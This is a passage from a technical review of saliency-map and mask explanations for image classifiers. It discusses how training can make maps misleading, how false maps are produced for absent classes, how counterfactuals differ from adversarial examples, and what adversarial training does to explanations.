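To test the remedy, Piland and colleagues trained networks to produce misleading maps that highlight the edges of the image. The networks first had to sort pictures of eyes into seven classes, such as real irises, printouts and patterned contact lenses. Their average accuracy score was 0.977, compared with 0.972 for networks trained with maps that people had drawn to mark useful features. Training networks to produce misleading maps therefore did not reduce accuracy on this task.

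They then retrained four ImageNet networks in the same way and compared the maps for 5,000 photographs before and after. The table gives the mean squared difference between the maps, each scaled from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM++ is an established variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately.

| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
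| Grad-CAM with the remedy | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| Grad-CAM++ with the remedy | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

On ResNet, the remedy reduced the typical difference at a point from about 0.48 to 0.24. It did not improve Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt. Grad-CAM++ was about as resistant without the subtraction as with it, so most of the protection in the last row comes from Grad-CAM++ itself.

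A small difference between maps isn't always the right result, because retraining may change which features a network uses, and a faithful map should then change too. Piland and colleagues report accuracy after misleading training only for the iris task, so for ImageNet we can't tell how much the networks themselves changed.

They also decided against the deletion test because it measures how the score responds to missing pixels rather than how easily training can alter a map. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a user who doubts a map might still want to try the test. If a map marks only the border and blurring the border leaves the score unchanged, the map is probably misleading. The check is not conclusive, because a blurred photograph may lie off the surface of natural photographs, where the model's predictions on ordinary pictures are a poor guide to its behaviour.

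### Detecting an attack from the mask

Maps can also help expose manipulation. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their deletion masks looked abnormal for photographs that an adversarial attack had altered to change the label. They trained a second network on 4,000 images to tell attacked photographs from clean ones from the masks alone. On 1,000 test images, it was right 93.6 percent of the time, far more often than networks that used other methods' maps.

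That accuracy would be less impressive where attacks are rare. Suppose 10 photographs in 10,000 have been attacked, and the detector has the same error rate on attacked and unattacked photographs. It would catch about nine of the ten but also raise about 640 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 70 would be genuine.

The result also covers only one type of attack, which targeted the label without accounting for the mask. Later work showed that an attacker can, in principle, manipulate the prediction and the map together. The detector may do no better against attacks that leave the label unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues took their target maps from other real photographs, so a successful manipulation produces a natural-looking map, which gives a detector trained to spot abnormal maps little to find.

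## Is the fault in the explanation or in the classifier?

An unfiltered mask search can mask a picture of a lizard so that the network VGG16 labels it "limousine" with a probability of 1, even if nobody has tampered with the original photograph or the classifier. We can blame the method, which would make all its other maps doubtful, or the classifier, which does classify the pattern as a limousine.

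### The argument from absent classes

The case against the method runs as follows:

1. Someone who presents a map for a class claims that it shows the evidence for that class in the photograph.
2. The procedure returns equally convincing maps for absent classes.
3. A result that we would get with or without the evidence can't tell us that the evidence is there.
4. The map for the predicted class comes from the same procedure.
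5. So that map alone does not support the claim that the photograph contains evidence for the predicted class.

Rudin's maps for "husky" and "flute" lead to the same conclusion, although there the method had merely ignored the class.

A likelihood ratio puts a number on the third step. Let $E$ mean that the photograph contains evidence for the class, and $M$ that the search returned a convincing map. Then

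$$\frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(\text{not }E\mid M)} = \frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(M\mid \text{not }E)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not }E)}$$

The last fraction gives the odds before we saw the map, and the likelihood ratio in the middle is the factor by which the map should change them. The ratio is large only if the method is sound, meaning it rarely supports false labels.

Without the gradient filter, Wagner and colleagues' search reached the absent class every time. It presumably reaches present classes just as reliably, so the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the map should not change our minds. With the filter, the rate for absent classes on VGG16 was 0.2 percent. If the filtered search reached present classes 95 percent of the time (an invented figure, since nobody has reported the real one), the ratio would be 475. Someone who had given the evidence a 50 percent chance of being present would then be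 99.8 percent sure of it, and someone who had given it a 0.1 percent chance would be 32 percent sure.

The ratio of 475 is also imprecise and depends on the choice of target classes. Two successes in 1,000 photographs are compatible with true rates between about 0.02 and 0.7 percent, so the ratio could be anywhere from 130 to 3,900. The targets were the least likely classes. If the filter let through 20 percent of the false explanations for a more similar class, such as another kind of lizard, the ratio would drop below 5.

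### Weak points in the premises

The second premise is that the false maps are convincing, but the 100 percent figure is based on the classifier's decisions, not on human judgements. The false limousine consists mostly of artificial structures, and a viewer might notice that it looks odd. If viewers accepted 20 percent of the false maps and 90 percent of the genuine ones, the ratio for a map they accepted would be 90 to 20, or 4.5.

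People may not be good at judging by eye whether the explanation or the classifier is at fault. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes research in which people guessed which label a machine had given to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at rates well above chance. Manufactured patterns can therefore look a little like the class even to people, though someone who guesses the label may still find the picture strange. Inspection by eye also measures how plausible a map looks, so viewers who reject every odd-looking map will reject some that are faithful to the classifier.

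An absent class can also have real evidence in its favour. Wagner and colleagues swapped the colour channels of photographs that VGG16 had classified correctly. Averaged over two swaps, 83.3 percent of 21 minivans kept their label, but only 8.3 percent of 42 school buses did. The network evidently relies on yellow to recognise a school bus. An empty map for "school bus" on a photograph of a yellow lorry would therefore hide evidence that the network uses, even though the photograph contains no school bus.

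The context around an object may be enough for a confident prediction. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for small sets of pixels from which a network still made the same prediction. For a photograph of a pizza, the set lay mainly on the rim of the plate and the table. For a giant panda it included bamboo, and for a traffic light it consisted of sky. If someone asked for an explanation of "giant panda" in a photograph of bamboo, a map that marked the bamboo could therefore correctly show what the classifier used.

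This objection means we should call fewer maps false, but some still are. For example, most of the false limousine consists of artificial structures that were not in the photograph of the agama.

The third and fourth premises hold only if we consider just whether a map appeared. A search also shows other things, such as how many pixels it needed. Carter and colleagues found that correctly classified images needed larger sets of pixels than misclassified ones, at every confidence threshold they tried. We would expect the opposite, because the networks were less confident about misclassified images and so should have needed more pixels to reach the threshold. The size of a map can therefore be informative even if its existence is not, but to use it we would first have to measure how sizes differ between present and absent classes.

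The same procedure could also keep real evidence where it exists and create patterns only where it doesn't. But in the agama photograph, the unfiltered search seems to have added structures even for the correct class, which suggests otherwise.

### Asking openly what would make it a limousine

The first premise fails if nobody claims that the map shows evidence in the photograph. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an input that would have changed the prediction. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a bank's software that refuses a loan. The applicant might learn that she would have received it with a salary €5,000 higher and one outstanding loan fewer. For an image $x$, the search looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

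$$d(x,x') + \lambda\, d'\big(f(x'),\,y_{\text{des}}\big)$$

where $d$ measures the change to the image and $d'$ the gap between the classifier's output and the desired class. The question "What would make this lizard a limousine?" assumes that there is no limousine, so a full answer deceives nobody.

A true counterfactual would have to penalise changes to the photograph, but the generation game penalises the pixels that the mask keeps. The optimiser therefore searches for an image close to plain grey that the classifier labels a limousine. This may not be the limousine image closest to the original photograph of a lizard, so the mask doesn't quite answer the counterfactual question.

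The same formula also produces adversarial examples. In the loan case, an applicant could trick the software by claiming two more pets than she has. Researchers disagree about what distinguishes such a trick from an explanation. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) consider the two formally equivalent but different in semantics. A salary means something to the applicant, but a list of changed pixel values does not. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

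Freiesleben objects that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. He imagines a classifier that is always right. If we search for the smallest change to an image that switches this classifier's answer from "3" to "9", we get a picture that really is a 9. Counterfactuals exist for this classifier but adversarial examples don't, so the two can't be the same. A lesser difference, he says, is that a counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, whereas an adversarial example still works if it is slightly further away.

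The false limousine is adversarial by his main test if people agree that the masked picture shows no limousine. But he allows that some inputs have no true label because they are unrealistic or experts disagree about them. A nearly grey picture with faint structures may be one of these, in which case the test would not settle whether it is adversarial.

Freiesleben also explains why searches on photographs so often end in misclassified pictures. Photographs of different classes lie far apart in the space of possible images, so the nearest input that the classifier labels differently is probably unlike any training photograph, and that label is unreliable.

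Newer methods are designed to keep the search among realistic pictures. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) run a targeted attack but use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to filter out meaningless noise. They also penalise changes to features that accompany a class but don't define it. This produces more sensible pictures, but they are somewhat less faithful to the classifier. If a classifier recognises pandas partly by bamboo, a penalty for changing the bamboo would tend to hide that.

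### The case against the classifier

A defender of the unfiltered method can agree that the limousine looks like nonsense and still argue that the fault is in the classifier. The masked picture is a valid input, and anyone can run the unaltered classifier on it and get "limousine". If the pattern is nonsense to us, then the classifier responds to nonsense, and an explanation should reveal that. On this view, smoothing the mask or filtering the gradient would only make the picture nicer and hide the classifier's fault.

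Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, provide the best support for this position. They argue that the patterns in adversarial examples are not nonsense at all, but real signs of a class that people don't notice. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it goes along with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst small change $\delta$ to the image:

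$$\text{useful:}\quad \mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a faint texture has a strength of 0.02 in photographs of limousines and −0.02 in all others. A classifier can use it to recognise limousines. But an attacker who can shift the strength by 0.05 can make the texture indicate the wrong class, so the texture is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so the classifier learns the texture along with the wheels.

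To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until a network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained new networks only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
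| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10 percent of the time. The last row is the stricter test because its new labels follow a fixed rule. With random labels, the alterations may leak a little visible information about the new class, and a follow-up analysis found a small leak. A fixed rule might label every altered dog "cat", so a network that learned the visible shapes would classify real dogs as cats and do badly on the test. These networks still got 43.7 percent right, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

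Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both faithful to a classifier and meaningful to people as long as the classifier relies on features that people cannot interpret. They also warn that methods which force explanations to look sensible hide predictive features that the classifier uses. This criticism seems to apply to the smoothness penalties in many mask methods.

But even if every adversarial pattern were a real sign of its class, it would still be an addition to the picture. In the experiment, an optimiser added the cat features to the photograph of a dog. Similarly, a mask that draws limousine features on a lizard shows what the classifier accepts as a limousine, not that the photograph contained those features. Under the conditions of the FGVis test, the original photograph had a limousine probability of at most about five in a million. A map that leads to a probability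 of 1 may faithfully explain the output for the altered picture, but it doesn't explain how the classifier scored the original.

Some adversarial patterns may not be features of the data. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network can't learn anything that generalises, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of network weights. We don't know how many of the patterns that masks create are adversarial bugs.

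### Confident predictions from scattered pixels

The case against the classifier is stronger when a network makes confident predictions from meaningless fragments of the original image, with nothing added. Carter and colleagues report this for the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, which have 1,024 pixels each. They replaced pixels one at a time with the average colour, always choosing the pixel whose replacement least reduced the network's confidence in its prediction, until only 5 percent, about 51 pixels, kept their original colours. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

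| Network | Full images | Its own 5% | Random 5% | New network trained on the chosen 5% | New network trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The networks were as accurate on the chosen pixels as on whole photographs, and slightly more confident. Four people classifying these fragments were right 19.2 percent of the time, compared with roughly 94 percent for people who see full images. On ImageNet, a network trained and tested on a tenth of each image's pixels reached 71.4 percent accuracy, compared with about 77 percent for an ordinary network on full images.

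Carter and colleagues take the success of the newly trained networks as proof that the fragments contain valid statistical signals. But another of their results suggests that the new networks may instead be copying the predictions of the network that selected the pixels. When they trained ResNet20 networks on pixels chosen by ResNet18, accuracy rose to 94.9 percent, compared with 92.5 percent for ResNet20 on full images. Removing 95 percent of a photograph can't add information about the object in it. The gain probably came from ResNet18, which had picked the pixels to support its own prediction, so the selection itself can reveal that prediction. Similarly, when ResNet18 networks were trained on VGG16's pixels, their accuracy fell from 95.2 to 92.6 percent, again close to that of the network that had chosen the pixels. L2X's one-pixel explanations of digits also encoded the prediction in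 the choice of pixel.

This alternative affects only the claim about valid signals. The original networks could not have learned a code, but they still made confident predictions from 51 scattered pixels.

Unlike the masks that produced the limousine, these fragments can't fade a pixel or tint it red, because a pixel's three colour channels are either all kept unchanged or all removed. The search can still create a new picture, because kept pixels form edges with the grey holes next to them, and there are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024.

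Carter and colleagues also searched only for the predicted class, which was correct for most of these photographs. Their result shows that a network can reach its prediction from very few pixels, but not that unmodified pixels can support an absent class. The evidence for that comes from a bird photograph that Gupta and colleagues studied, in which real pixels on a grey background gave "frog" an average probability of 0.71. One photograph is weak evidence, but it would be easy to repeat Carter and colleagues' search with absent classes as targets.

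### Other networks and other backgrounds

If the fragments contained signals that any good classifier uses, other networks should also classify them correctly, but mostly they did not. ResNet18 classified its own fragments with 94.8 percent accuracy. On the same fragments, a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, reached 25.8 percent, VGG16 27.5 percent and ResNet20 29.2 percent. All three did better than chance, but much worse than we would expect if the fragments showed the object.

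Carter and colleagues infer that the data contain many different patterns and that each network relies on its own selection. The result is also consistent with the pixels and holes together exploiting the weights of a single network. When they averaged the outputs of several networks as a remedy, the combined classifier needed more pixels to reach the same confidence, as expected if exploiting one network's quirks is no longer enough. Another remedy, training with a random fifth of the pixels missing, had a similar effect. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy by one point on ordinary images and raised it by five points on corrupted ones. Because this training exposes the network to holes, the effect suggests that their unfamiliarity contributed to the original result.

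Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the pictures relabelled by a fixed rule. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. By contrast, Nakkiran's adversarial examples did not transfer to other networks, and networks could not learn from them. Transfer is therefore decent evidence that a pattern is a feature of the data and not a quirk of one network. But we can't tell from transfer whether the pattern was already in the photograph, because an added feature transfers too.

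A change of background can help with that. If we keep the mask but replace the grey with blur, noise or another colour, evidence that was in the photograph should mostly survive, while shapes that depend on a contrast with grey should fall apart. Carter and colleagues used only one replacement colour, so we don't know how their fragments would fare. The two checks complement each other:

| Works with other backgrounds | Works on other networks | Most likely reading |
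|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The photograph contains something that classifiers generally count as evidence |
| Yes | No | The photograph contains something that only this network counts as evidence |
| No | Yes | The mask created a pattern that classifiers generally accept |
| No | No | The mask created a pattern that exploits this network |

In the first two cases, a full map for an absent class is faithful, and any fault lies with the classifier or its training data. In the last two, the method has added something that was not in the photograph and presented it as part of the photograph, though the classifier may still be at fault for accepting it. These readings are uncertain because a new background can also disturb a network for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A researcher would have to run the same checks on classes that are present and see how much real evidence survives.

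### Classifiers trained to resist attack

We can also keep the explanation method and change the classifier. Adversarial training applies the most damaging small changes to each training image and trains the network to give the right label anyway. If brittle features are the problem, a network trained this way should have fewer of them for the optimiser to exploit.

The evidence so far is indirect. Carter and colleagues found that one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 also made confident predictions from meaningless fragments, but they show only examples and report no measurements. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared gradient maps from ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three image datasets. Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them steadier when the researchers added noise to the image. But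 the maps changed more relative to changes in the network's scores, and accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.9 to 80.5 percent.

Smoothing the network's internal responses during training recovered some of the lost stability. In a study with 65 participants, people rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and more trustworthy. These ratings measure plausibility, and the study computed every map for the predicted class, so it doesn't show what maps the same networks would produce for "limousine".

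*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for the sparser maps. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$, a linear score with weights $w$ can change by at most $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so training against such attacks favours weights with a small total size. Suppose the second of two pixels is always twice as bright as the first. The weights (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 1) then give every photograph the same score, but their totals are 1.2 and 1. Adversarial training pushes the weights towards the second pair, whose map leaves out the first pixel entirely, although that pixel is just as informative about the class. Lunk and colleagues prove a related result for networks with two layers, in the limit of many neurons, abundant data and very weak attacks. The result explains why the maps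 are sparse but does not show whether they mark real evidence.

Adversarial training may not stop a mask from creating a limousine, because it protects the network against small changes to training photographs. In the experiments of Bhusal and colleagues, these changes were about 25 brightness levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and a single level for their ImageNet subset. A mask can move a pixel all the way to grey, and the generation game starts from a grey picture that resembles no training photograph.

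An obvious test is to run the unfiltered search for absent classes on an adversarially trained network. If the success rate fell from 100 percent to near zero, brittle features in the classifier would have been a main cause of the false explanations. If the rate stayed high, the masks might look more like limousines, since Qiao and colleagues note that some counterfactual methods use robust networks to produce changes that people can recognise. Such masks would be more deceptive than the faint patterns on VGG16. Even Freiesleben's perfect classifier would not prevent this, because it would correctly label a well-drawn limousine that was not in the original photograph.
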